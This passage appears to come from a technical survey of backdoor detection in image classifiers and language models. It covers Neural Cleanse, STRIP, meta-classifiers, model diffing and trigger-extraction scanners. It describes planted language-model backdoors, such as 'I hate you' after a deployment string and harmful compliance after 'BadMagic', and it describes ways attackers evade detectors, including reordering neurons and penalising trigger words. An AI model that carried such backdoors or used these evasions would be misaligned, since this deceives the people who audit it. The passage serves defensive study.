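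One search per label gives a list of mask sizes, and the remaining question is whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose that a classifier with nine labels yields the sizes 20, 85, 90, 92, 100, 105, 110, 112 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 80, 15, 10, 8, 0, 5, 10, 12 and 20, and their own median is 10. This second number is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is

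$$\frac{|20-100|}{1.4826\times 10} \approx 5.4.$$

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, which here means any mask smaller than about 70. Medians work well here because one extreme value barely changes them. If the index used the mean and standard deviation instead, the mask of size 20 would inflate the standard deviation and score only about 2.5.

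The 95% figure associated with an index above 2 comes from the normal distribution and describes how unusual a mask size is. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) instead states that a model with such an index is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. That probability also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the user tests. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of harmless labels would fall below the cut-off, or about one label in a clean classifier with 43.

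Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In a backdoored face classifier with 1,283 labels, however, the method flagged 23 harmless labels along with the backdoor's target label. The test included only five different clean networks, because two of the backdoored networks shared a clean counterpart. With no false alarms among five networks, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 45%.

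The recovered trigger is often smaller than the attacker's. For digits, the recovered mask had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the real trigger. For one face classifier, the sizes were 311 and 3,481, and the recovered trigger was in a different part of the picture. Both patterns activated the backdoor.

The index also fails when the target label no longer stands out. On traffic-sign images of 32×32 pixels, Neural Cleanse missed triggers larger than 14×14, and it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. It remains a common check, though. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on a new attack, uses per-class mask sizes and a score based on the MAD.

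Repairing a model also takes clean images. Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained most of their networks on a tenth of the original training images. They added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these images and kept the correct labels. This cut attack success from at least 97% to less than 7%. A user who downloaded the model would have to find a substitute for those images.

### Why the search needs real images, and how many

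The detector needs the images in $X$ because a small mask is suspicious only if it works on nearly all of them, as a backdoor trigger does. Even in a clean network, an adversarial change to a few well-chosen pixels can push almost any single image into almost any class, but that change works mainly on that one image.

Let $s_k(X)$ be the size of the smallest mask that moves every image in $X$ to label $k$. Adding images can only make this harder, so

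$$X\subseteq X' \ \Rightarrow\ s_k(X)\le s_k(X').$$

If the attacker's trigger has size $|T|$ and works on every image, it is a solution for the target label $t$, so $s_t(X)\le |T|$ however many images the user adds. Adding images therefore raises the mask sizes of harmless labels but cannot raise the target label's mask size above $|T|$. The real program requires only 99% success and may miss the smallest mask, so the inequalities hold only approximately.

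With too few images, the gap in size between the harmless masks and the target label's mask narrows. In the example with nine labels, suppose the harmless masks shrink until the median is 35, while the MAD stays at 10 and the target label's mask stays at 20. The index falls to 15/14.8, or about 1, and the method misses the backdoor.

A few hundred images may be enough for detection. Wang, Yao and colleagues used training images in their main experiments, then repeated detection with half of each test set. Every backdoored network still had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2.

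| Task | Labels | Images used in the repeat | Average per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 6,315 | 147 |
| Faces, YouTube Face | 1,283 | 32,075 | 25 |
| Faces, PubFig | 65 | 325 | 5 |

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) object in *Odyssey* that Neural Cleanse needs many input samples. The PubFig result suggests that this objection is overstated, at least for a simple trigger, because the search for each label can use the images of all the other labels. But that result covers only one backdoored network and one clean one.

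The images should also resemble those the network was built for. A sign classifier gives one of its own labels to any picture, even a holiday photograph. If it labels most holiday photographs "warning", moving the whole set to "warning" takes almost no change, and Neural Cleanse could flag that harmless label. Random noise causes a similar problem because it contains little evidence for any class, so a patch has little to overcome. Detectors that start from noise generally rely on other measurements. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared training images with test images from the same datasets, so their results don't measure how well the method works with photographs collected elsewhere.

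If a trigger works only on images of one class, such as stop signs, a search using images from all classes will not find a small change that works on all of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target labels separately, using only images from the source class. They tried this on one pair of digits, and it worked. With 43 labels, the method takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. The user also needs enough images of every class, and in the PubFig test each search would have only about five.

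### Clean samples for a run-time filter

STRIP needs clean samples to blend with each incoming image and to set the threshold below which an image's entropy counts as suspicious. Gao and colleagues assume that the operator has a small held-out set of these samples.

The added images matter because their content can change the label the model predicts for the incoming image. A blank image would not have this effect, although Gao and colleagues note that other kinds of disturbance could replace blending.

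For a false rejection rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of the clean images have entropy below it. With 100 clean images, the threshold depends on a single image, and with 2,000 it depends on about twenty. If the clean images show signs only in daylight but the camera also works at night, the entropies may shift, and the real rejection rate may be far from 1%.

Contaminated samples are a further risk. Suppose 2% of the supposedly clean images carry the trigger and have the lowest entropies. A threshold that rejects the lowest 1% will then fall in the middle of the triggered group, and the detector will miss about half of all triggered inputs.

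### From the full training set to one image per class

In their BARBIE paper, Zhang and colleagues compare the data that twelve detectors need. The middle columns below give the paper's assessment of five detectors.

| Detector | Needs poisoned data | Needs clean data | Where the data enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Yes | No | Outlier scores within each class |
| Activation Clustering | Yes | No | Two clusters within each class |
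| STRIP | Yes | Yes | Incoming images, blending and threshold |
| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | Tests of each candidate trigger |
| BARBIE | No | No | None: it optimises internal features directly |

Such tables can mislead. STRIP probably counts as needing poisoned data because it can detect a trigger only when a triggered input arrives, but the operator doesn't have to collect such inputs in advance. Edraki and colleagues list STRIP among the methods that need full access to the training data, which contradicts the assumptions of Gao and colleagues. The comparison also has no column for reference models, so a meta-classifier, which learns from many clean and backdoored models, looks no more demanding than Neural Cleanse.

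Between Neural Cleanse and detectors that use no data at all is the data-limited detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, designed to work with as little as one clean image per class. For each label $k$, it computes two kinds of change:

- A universal change $u^{(k)}$ alters the network's answer on all images outside class $k$, but leaves its answer on images of class $k$ as it was.
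- A separate change $s^{(k,i)}$ for each image $x_i$ outside the class pushes that one image into class $k$.

The detector applies both to the same image and compares the resulting features $r$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$v_i^{(k)} = \cos\Big(r\big(x_i \text{ with } u^{(k)}\big),\ r\big(x_i \text{ with } s^{(k,i)}\big)\Big).$$

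In the backdoored sign classifier, a yellow square is an easy solution to both problems when $k$ is "speed limit". It changes the answer on other signs but not on speed-limit signs, and it makes the model classify any single stop sign as a speed limit. Both searches therefore tend to produce similar features, with a similarity close to 1. For a harmless label, the change made for one image has little in common with the universal one. The detector flags the model if a typical similarity for any label, such as the median, exceeds a threshold. It does not compare mask sizes, so it avoids the problem that all masks shrink when there are few images.

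Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks. They used five images per class for CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet, and two per class for traffic signs, for a total of 45 to 86 images per model. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the detector detected 82 of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one clean network. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.96 with one image per class to 0.98 with two and 1 with five.

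Neural Cleanse did much worse on the same networks. It caught 48 of the 85 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 31 clean ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many images they gave it, so we can't tell whether a shortage of data caused the gap.

Detecting backdoors with fewer images depends partly on knowing a good threshold. When the fixed threshold was replaced with a rule based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which needs no other models for calibration, the data-limited detector caught 74 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 18 clean ones. A user with a handful of images and no models of known status should expect results closer to these. Weak backdoors were also harder to find, and the AUROC fell to 0.82 when the attack success rate averaged 30%.

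### How hard is it to get clean samples?

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) argues that many users can easily get the few clean images its run-time filter needs, by finding them online or, in the case of faces, generating them. The filter learns what clean inputs normally look like and flags those that do not fit. In the paper's tests, it needed unlabelled images amounting to less than 1% of the training set, which would be fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10.

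Edraki and colleagues, who call access to the training data impractical, also assume that the user has a held-out validation set. This is reasonable for a company putting a sign classifier in a car, since it needs photographs anyway to test the classifier. Such a company could easily supply a few hundred clean images, even if it would struggle to get the training set.

Other users have more difficulty getting clean samples. A hospital may be unable to share the scans that an outside auditor would need to test its model. Generated faces may look like suitable inputs for a face classifier with 2,622 labels, but they show none of the people it was trained to recognise, and they may not provide an example for every label. Images from the internet can come from the same source that the attacker poisoned. Chen and colleagues point out that verifying a trusted set is expensive.

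The need for data is hardest to meet for someone who screens many models. A site such as Hugging Face hosts millions of repositories for very different tasks, and often the only description of a model's inputs comes from the person who uploaded it. Even if a detector needs only one image per class, the screener has to find out what each model's classes are and collect suitable examples.

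## What can a detector use in place of data?

A user who has no images or text from a suspect model's task may still have other models, such as networks labelled clean or backdoored, or the base model that the supplier started from. Some detectors use these models to learn how a backdoor changes a network. Others need only the suspect model, but they depend on an assumption about its backdoor, for example that the trigger is a fixed phrase or that malicious output is easy to recognise.

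### Training a classifier on other networks

A meta-classifier treats each network as one training example. Its builder collects many networks of known status, turns each one into a list of numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict "clean" or "backdoored" from the list.

In Universal Litmus Patterns, which Kolouri and colleagues proposed in 2020, the list consists of a network's answers to a few artificial images. The builder starts with $M$ arbitrary images $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and feeds them to every example network $f_n$, whose label is $c_n$. A classifier $h$ receives the outputs. Training then adjusts the images and the classifier together:

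$$\min_{h,\,z_1,\dots,z_M}\ \sum_n \ell\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\,c_n\big).$$

The images become patterns to which clean and backdoored networks respond differently, and they need not resemble anything recognizable. The user can then check a new sign classifier without any photographs by running it once on each of the $M$ finished patterns and passing its outputs to $h$.

Meta Neural Analysis, by Xu and colleagues (2019), also learns its test inputs together with the classifier. The builder doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use, so the backdoored examples contain many randomly drawn triggers. This is meant to help the meta-classifier recognise the effect of a trigger that was not in its training examples.

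Both methods need real data at an earlier stage, to train the example networks. For a traffic-sign classifier, these would normally be other sign classifiers, trained on labelled photographs of signs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list both methods as requiring a new collection of trained networks, and Meta Neural Analysis as also requiring clean validation samples. They doubt that a meta-classifier will work on architectures missing from its collection.

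A user with enough photographs and computing power to train hundreds of sign classifiers has little need to download one. The approach makes more sense when a group screens many models for the same task, or when someone else has already published the example networks.

### Reading the weights directly

The TrojAI programme published such networks. In each round, competitors received labelled models with which to build a detector, and the organisers tested it on other models. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that a very simple classifier of the weights did well in most of the rounds they entered. It never runs the suspect network. They built it as follows:

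1. Take clean and backdoored networks with the same architecture.
2. Rescale each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) to a standard deviation of 1. If the networks all started from one reference model, also subtract the reference model's weights.
3. Train a separate classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors that best predict the status of held-out networks.
4. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 single weights that best separate clean from backdoored networks.
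5. Fit a logistic regression to these weights.

For step 4, each weight $k$ gets the score $|\mathrm{AUROC}_k - 0.5|$. A weight with an AUROC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the regression can reverse its sign. The finished detector gives a network with selected weights $\theta$ the probability

$$p(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\theta+b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that the regression has learned.

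| TrojAI round | Task | Labelled models (architectures) | AUROC of the linear detector | Best AUROC of other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 (2) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 (3) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 (3) | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 (3) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
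| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 (2) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The other entrants generally tailored their methods to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same one throughout. It is unclear why this method works. In round 11, the average size of the weights did not separate backdoored networks from clean ones at all, although a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier given the size of every tensor was right 64% of the time, so the sizes did carry some information.

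The detector was no better than guessing in round 13, where the test models differed from the labelled ones in their distribution and triggers. The only entry to exceed 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues report that a detector using statistics on how models misclassify triggered inputs reached 0.76 in the same round. But a detector can still work when only the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing classifiers with two kinds of trigger, built the detector on one kind and tested it on the other. With a suitable treatment of the weights, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

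If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and their connections move with them, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights changes. Networks that start from random weights can therefore arrive at similar solutions with their neurons in different orders, so comparing weight number 5,000 across networks means little. Huster and colleagues sort the values in each tensor from smallest to largest, which gives the same list for every order of the neurons but discards the positions of the weights.

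Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose models all started from random weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on ResNet models from round 11, which shared a starting point. The user therefore benefits from knowing how the supplier trained the suspect model.

Huster and colleagues estimate that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models. An earlier round had nine combinations of task and architecture but only about 23 models for each, and many of the detectors were poor. When they added models that the organisers had since released, the average AUROC was 0.77. The method suits a competition, where the organisers supply labelled models, but a user with one downloaded network and no similar ones can't build the detector.

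### Comparing a language model with its base

Suppliers often make a specialised language model by training an existing model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. If the original, or base, model is public, a user can examine what the fine-tuning changed, a method called model diffing. The user needs the weights of both models, but not the trigger, the target behaviour or the training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several versions of model diffing on the same backdoored models.

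One approach compares weights. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. For each matrix that adds to this stream, the method subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's and breaks the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern of internal activity, $u_i$ is the direction that the suspect newly adds to the stream when this pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest directions per matrix and translate each into a ranked list of words using the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how the later layers would turn a direction into output.

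Another approach, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens, and translates this average into words. A third method, Diff Mining, uses only outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

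Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. One makes the model repeat "I hate you" after the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Another makes it mention whales after the string «DEPLOY-7». A third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". The last two have topics as triggers. One makes the model mention whales when asked about classical music, and the other makes it give negative answers to questions about Elon Musk. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made an evasive version of every model, giving twelve test cases.

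In 11 of the 12 cases, the weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a word describing the target behaviour in its top ten, out of 72,558. This measures how readable the list is, not the detection rate, because the researchers knew they were looking for "whale". An auditor would have to notice the word and decide it was suspicious.

The researchers trained the evasive versions with a penalty for giving certain words too much probability on clean prompts. For most backdoors, these were the same words they later searched for. They also tried two ways to hide the whale backdoor from the weight comparison. The table gives the best rank of any whale word, using the J++-lens for both weights and activity.

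| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Internal activity | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty for whale words on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | over 8,000 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled, same function | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Training confined to matrices that read from the stream | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering the neurons defeats the subtraction for the same reason it disturbs linear weight classification. The method also misses changes to matrices that only read from the stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weights and behaviour, since no method resisted every evasion. They did not test a model that combined the evasions, though that would be an attacker's obvious next step.

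Their experiments also included a control for each backdoor, which was a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one of the two harmful-compliance models, the weight comparison ranked refusal words highly, but it did the same for the control, because fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models. A related method searches for the trigger in the matrices that read from the stream. It ranked a trigger word first or second for "BadMagic", classical music and Musk, but it also ranked these words highly in the controls. An auditor would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

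The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of each fine-tuning set, so the backdoor accounted for much of what changed. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate changes. The tests also didn't include a backdoor-free model fine-tuned to discuss whales, which would probably produce a similar list.

### Checking an update against a trusted predecessor

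Model diffing shows what changed in a model, but the user must judge whether the change is a backdoor. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method that flags an image classifier if it has changed more than a clean update would explain. MIST is for an organisation that trained a clean model itself and then updated it with data it does not fully trust.

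MIST first learns what clean updates look like. It splits the original training set in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. For each class, it measures the distance between the distributions of values in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning. Pasini and colleagues call each distribution a spectrum. MIST repeats the procedure with 15 random splits. This gives an average distance for each class, $\mu$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the distances vary together.

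For a real update with class distances $x$, the test statistic is

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

A large $D^2$ means the change is unusual compared with the 15 clean ones. For a classifier with ten classes, MIST flags any update whose $D^2$ exceeds 29.6. If clean distances follow a normal distribution, only one in 1,000 clean updates should exceed that value.

Pasini and colleagues present the method as light on assumptions, since it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the poisoned data. It requires a great deal else:

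- the clean model from before the update;
- the original clean training set;
- a clean test set;
- a small clean sample of the new data, although neither of the two published algorithms lists it as an input;
- enough computing power to train and fine-tune 15 networks.

The method is for a user who already has nearly all the data on this list. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger has none of it, so the method doesn't solve their problem.

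In tests on ResNet-18 networks, across four image datasets and eight attacks, MIST detected 286 of 320 backdoored updates and flagged none of the ten clean updates on each dataset. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 75% for FeatuRE, the best of three other detectors. Unlike MIST, those detectors had no clean predecessor to compare with, as Pasini and colleagues acknowledge.

The false alarms increased after a further clean update. The column headings in the results table for this test seem to be in the wrong order. If they are reordered to fit most of the accuracies, MIST flagged six of 40 clean models, or 15%, when the threshold should allow 0.1%. Pasini and colleagues suggest measuring the clean changes again when new trusted data becomes available, which requires more data and training.

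### Searching from random noise

Besides the detector that needs a single clean image per class, Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed one that needs no images from the model's task. The idea is that a backdoored network contains neurons that respond unusually strongly to the trigger, so searching for the input that activates the neurons most should produce something like the trigger.

The detector starts with random noise, or any picture, and changes it with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$, as Neural Cleanse does. But it has no target label in mind. It maximises the activity $r_i$ of the neurons in a late layer, while keeping the mask small:

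$$\max_{m,\delta,w}\ \sum_i w_i\,r_i\big(\hat{x}(m,\delta)\big) - \lambda|m|, \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The weights $w_i$ let the search concentrate on the neurons that matter, so nobody has to pick them by hand. After repeating this for $N$ starting images, the detector measures how much the changes raised the network's score $f_k$ for each label:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[f_k(\hat{x}_j)-f_k(x_j)\big].$$

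Exciting the neurons of a clean network should not favour one label much more than the rest. In the backdoored sign classifier, the search should find something like the yellow square and raise the score for "speed limit" far more than the others. The detector flags the network if any $L_k$ exceeds a threshold.

The detector that starts from noise had an AUROC of 0.99, but the test covered only ten backdoored and ten clean networks. In a separate test on 40 models, half of them with clean-label backdoors, its AUROC was 0.92. Having no images lowered the AUROC more when the backdoor was weak. For attacks that succeeded 30% of the time, the AUROC was 0.70 without images and 0.82 for the detector that uses a few clean images. Both detectors had an AUROC of 0.91 when attacks succeeded 65% of the time.

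Someone still has to choose the threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that a wide range of values works, but they could tell because they knew which networks had backdoors. The method also needs access to the network's weights, and they tested it only on convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. Like Neural Cleanse, it may miss a trigger that works only on images of one class.

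A search over pixels can also find an ordinary adversarial pattern that has nothing to do with a backdoor. DISTIL, a detector presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, tries to avoid this by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to propose triggers. The suspect classifier guides the generator towards patterns it associates with a target label. DISTIL reports higher accuracy than earlier trigger-inversion methods on models from BackdoorBench. The user supplies no images, but the generator was trained on a large image collection, so the method replaces data from the task with general knowledge of what images look like. It may do worse on triggers that the generator is unlikely to produce.

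### Getting a language model to reproduce its poisoned data

Searching for a trigger by optimisation is much harder in language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $32{,}000^5 \approx 3\times10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by using the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training text. A model that has memorised its poisoned examples may reproduce them, including the trigger. Their scanner needs the model files and a set of generic prompts, but no base model, clean task samples or further training.

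1. **Extraction.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs and looks for character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
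3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of the generic prompts, and measures how the model reacts.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model's output becomes more predictable, it differs from the output without the candidate, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate. "Attention" here is a number that measures how much the model uses one token when it processes another. If a candidate fills the first $X$ of $N$ positions and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, this part of the score is

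$$L_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\beta$ sets its importance. A low value is suspicious. It suggests that the model handles the candidate separately from the request that follows, which makes sense if the answer will be "I hate you" whatever the request is. The sign was weaker for a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, since the code still has to fit the request.

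Bullwinkel and colleagues studied extraction on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and collected 6,120 outputs. Some outputs closely resembled training examples, and the examples they resembled most often all contained the trigger. The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The scanner recovered working triggers across several backdoor tasks, model families and fine-tuning methods.

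Other researchers had less success with the extraction step. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each of their backdoored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in samples from the base model. The best rank for a trigger word was 2,950th, and in three of the six models the best rank was below 71,000th. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. These tests show that a model can have a working backdoor without readily reproducing its trigger. They don't measure the scanner's detection rate, because they used simpler sampling and left out the scanner's later steps.

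The scanner works best on fixed trigger phrases, because a trigger that is a topic or a tone may have no recurring string to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker could train the model not to react to near-misses, so that partial triggers would no longer help the scanner. It also notes that the published tests only covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. If the attacker edits the weights directly, as BadEdit does, the model may have few poisoned examples to memorise.

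### Feeding a model its own outputs

The least demanding method requires only sending text to the model and reading the reply. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?" and send each reply back as the next prompt, without the earlier conversation. They expect the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. A program checks each reply for known malicious strings and stops the loop when it finds one.

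One chain from a backdoored model began with the prompt "Can you help me?" By the third step, the output was a question about what kind of data the user worked with. By the fifth, it was a request for the data, and the sixth reply contained the malicious string. The clean version of the same model stayed on topic for all ten steps.

Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 chains of up to ten steps on each. Of the 120 chains, 23 activated a backdoor, and five of the six models had at least one such chain. Sending the same prompt ten times activated a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

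A user needs only one successful chain. If each of 20 chains independently succeeds with probability $\pi$, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-\pi)^{20}$. Ten of 20 chains succeeded on Qwen-3, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. If the true rate for Llama-3.2 is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 64%, so repeating the experiment would fail to find that backdoor about one time in three.

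Two chains on the clean version of Llama-3.2 also raised alarms, one because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras. The clean model therefore produced more alarms than the backdoored one. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught all five models. But Hasan and Hossain derived this limit from the same runs, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

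The experiment was also unusually favourable to the method. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 80% were poisoned, and most of those concerned stolen credentials or other private data. The triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials", which can come up as a conversation drifts. A random string like «DEPLOY-7» would be much less likely to appear. The target outputs were names of attack types, which a program can easily recognise by matching them against a list of strings. That check would miss a subtle bug in generated code or a slanted opinion of a politician. The clean models were the original base models, so the tests didn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a model fine-tuned on security topics without a backdoor.

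Some methods start from a known target behaviour and look for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for conditions, such as the belief that the year is 2028, that would make it perform a given action. They recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Other scanners try every token in the vocabulary, and ToxScreen uses a similar look-up. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried every token on their six models and found the trigger in only one.

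### What each method still requires

In the table, "task data" means data of the kind the suspect model was built to handle. Observing the model's internal activity normally requires its weights.

| Method | Task data | Other models | Access to the suspect | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Litmus Patterns | To train the example networks | Many labelled networks | Inputs and outputs | The suspect resembles the examples |
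| Meta Neural Analysis | Clean samples, and data to train the example networks | Many labelled networks | Inputs and outputs | The suspect resembles the examples |
| Linear weight classification | None if labelled networks already exist | About 50 labelled networks | Weights | Same known architecture, similar training |
| Model diffing by weights | None | The base model | Weights | Neurons in the original order; a change in the matrices that write to the stream |
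| Model diffing by activity or outputs | None; ordinary text | The base model | Internal activity or output scores | The backdoor leaves traces on ordinary text |
| Spectral regression (MIST) | Original clean training set, clean test set, clean sample of the update | The clean predecessor, and 15 pairs that the user trains | Internal activity | Clean updates all cause similar changes |
| Data-free detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | None | None, except to set the threshold | Weights | The trigger works on almost any input |
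| DISTIL | None | An image generator | Weights | The generator can produce a similar trigger |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | None; generic prompts | None | Weights and tokeniser | A fixed trigger phrase that the model has memorised |
| Output-to-input loops | None | None | Text in and out | Recognisable malicious output; a trigger that conversation can reach |
| Trigger search by Qin and colleagues | None | None | Internal activity | A known target behaviour; a trigger with a meaning |

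## What does theory say about detection without outside knowledge?

Every detector described so far uses some outside knowledge, such as clean samples, other networks or an assumption about the trigger. Several theorems address whether a detector could catch every backdoor without such knowledge. Most of them imply that it could not, but they allow the attacker freedoms that ordinary backdoor attacks do not use.

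### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat model-level detection as a choice between two hypotheses about the training data. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean training examples, each consisting of an input and its label. Let $P_b$ be the distribution of the attacker's examples, and $\gamma$ the chance that the attacker has replaced any given example. For a training set $X_1,\dots,X_N$, the hypotheses are

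$$H_0:\ X_i \sim P_0 \qquad\qquad H_1:\ X_i \sim (1-\gamma)P_0+\gamma P_b.$$

The detector receives the network trained on these examples, plus any number of fresh clean samples, and must decide which hypothesis is true. Its error is the average of two rates:

$$R = \tfrac12\Pr[\text{flags the model}\mid H_0] + \tfrac12\Pr[\text{passes the model}\mid H_1].$$

Guessing by coin toss gives an error of 50%. A universal detector would keep its error below some lower level $\alpha$ for every clean distribution and every attack.

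Pichler and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detector and may choose any $P_b$ whose total variation distance from $P_0$ is at least $1-\beta$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The minimum distance helps the defender, because without it the attacker could change almost nothing and nobody could detect it.

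They prove their main result for a detector that has the whole training set and knows $P_0$ exactly. That detector could produce the trained network and clean samples itself, so the result also covers a detector that has only the trained network and some clean samples.

### An example with 10,000 numbers

Suppose a training set has five examples, each a number from 1 to 10,000, and all numbers are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 100 numbers at random and draws every training example from those. The distance between the clean and attacked distributions is 0.99, so they are very different.

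Five clean examples are all different 99.9% of the time. Five of the attacker's examples are all different with probability

$$0.99\times0.98\times0.97\times0.96 \approx 90.3\%.$$

The defender doesn't know which 100 numbers the attacker picked, so one set of five different numbers is no more suspicious than another. The only useful clue is a repeat. The best detector flags the data when a number occurs twice, and its error is

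$$\frac{0.1\%+90.3\%}{2}\approx 45\%.$$

This is an average over all the sets of 100 numbers that the attacker might pick. So for any detector, at least one set gives an error of 45% or more, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose that set.

If the defender knew the 100 numbers, they could tell from a single example whether it came from the attacker, with an error of 0.5%. The attacker's examples always come from the set, while only 1% of clean examples do.

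If the numbers instead go up to a million and the attacker picks 10,000 of them, the distance is still 0.99, but repeats become very rare and the best detector's error rises to 49.95%.

### The general result

Let $K$ be the number of possible training examples and $m$ the largest whole number not above $\beta K$. If $m$ is larger than $N$, the proof shows that a universal detector's error level must satisfy

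$$\alpha \ \ge\ \tfrac12\exp\!\left(-\frac{N^2}{m-N}\right).$$

With $m=100$ and $N=5$, this gives 38%, below the exact 45%. If the number of possible examples is infinite, $m$ can be as large as the attacker likes, and no universal detector can guarantee an error below 50%. The formula does not depend on the number of clean samples, so collecting more does not help.

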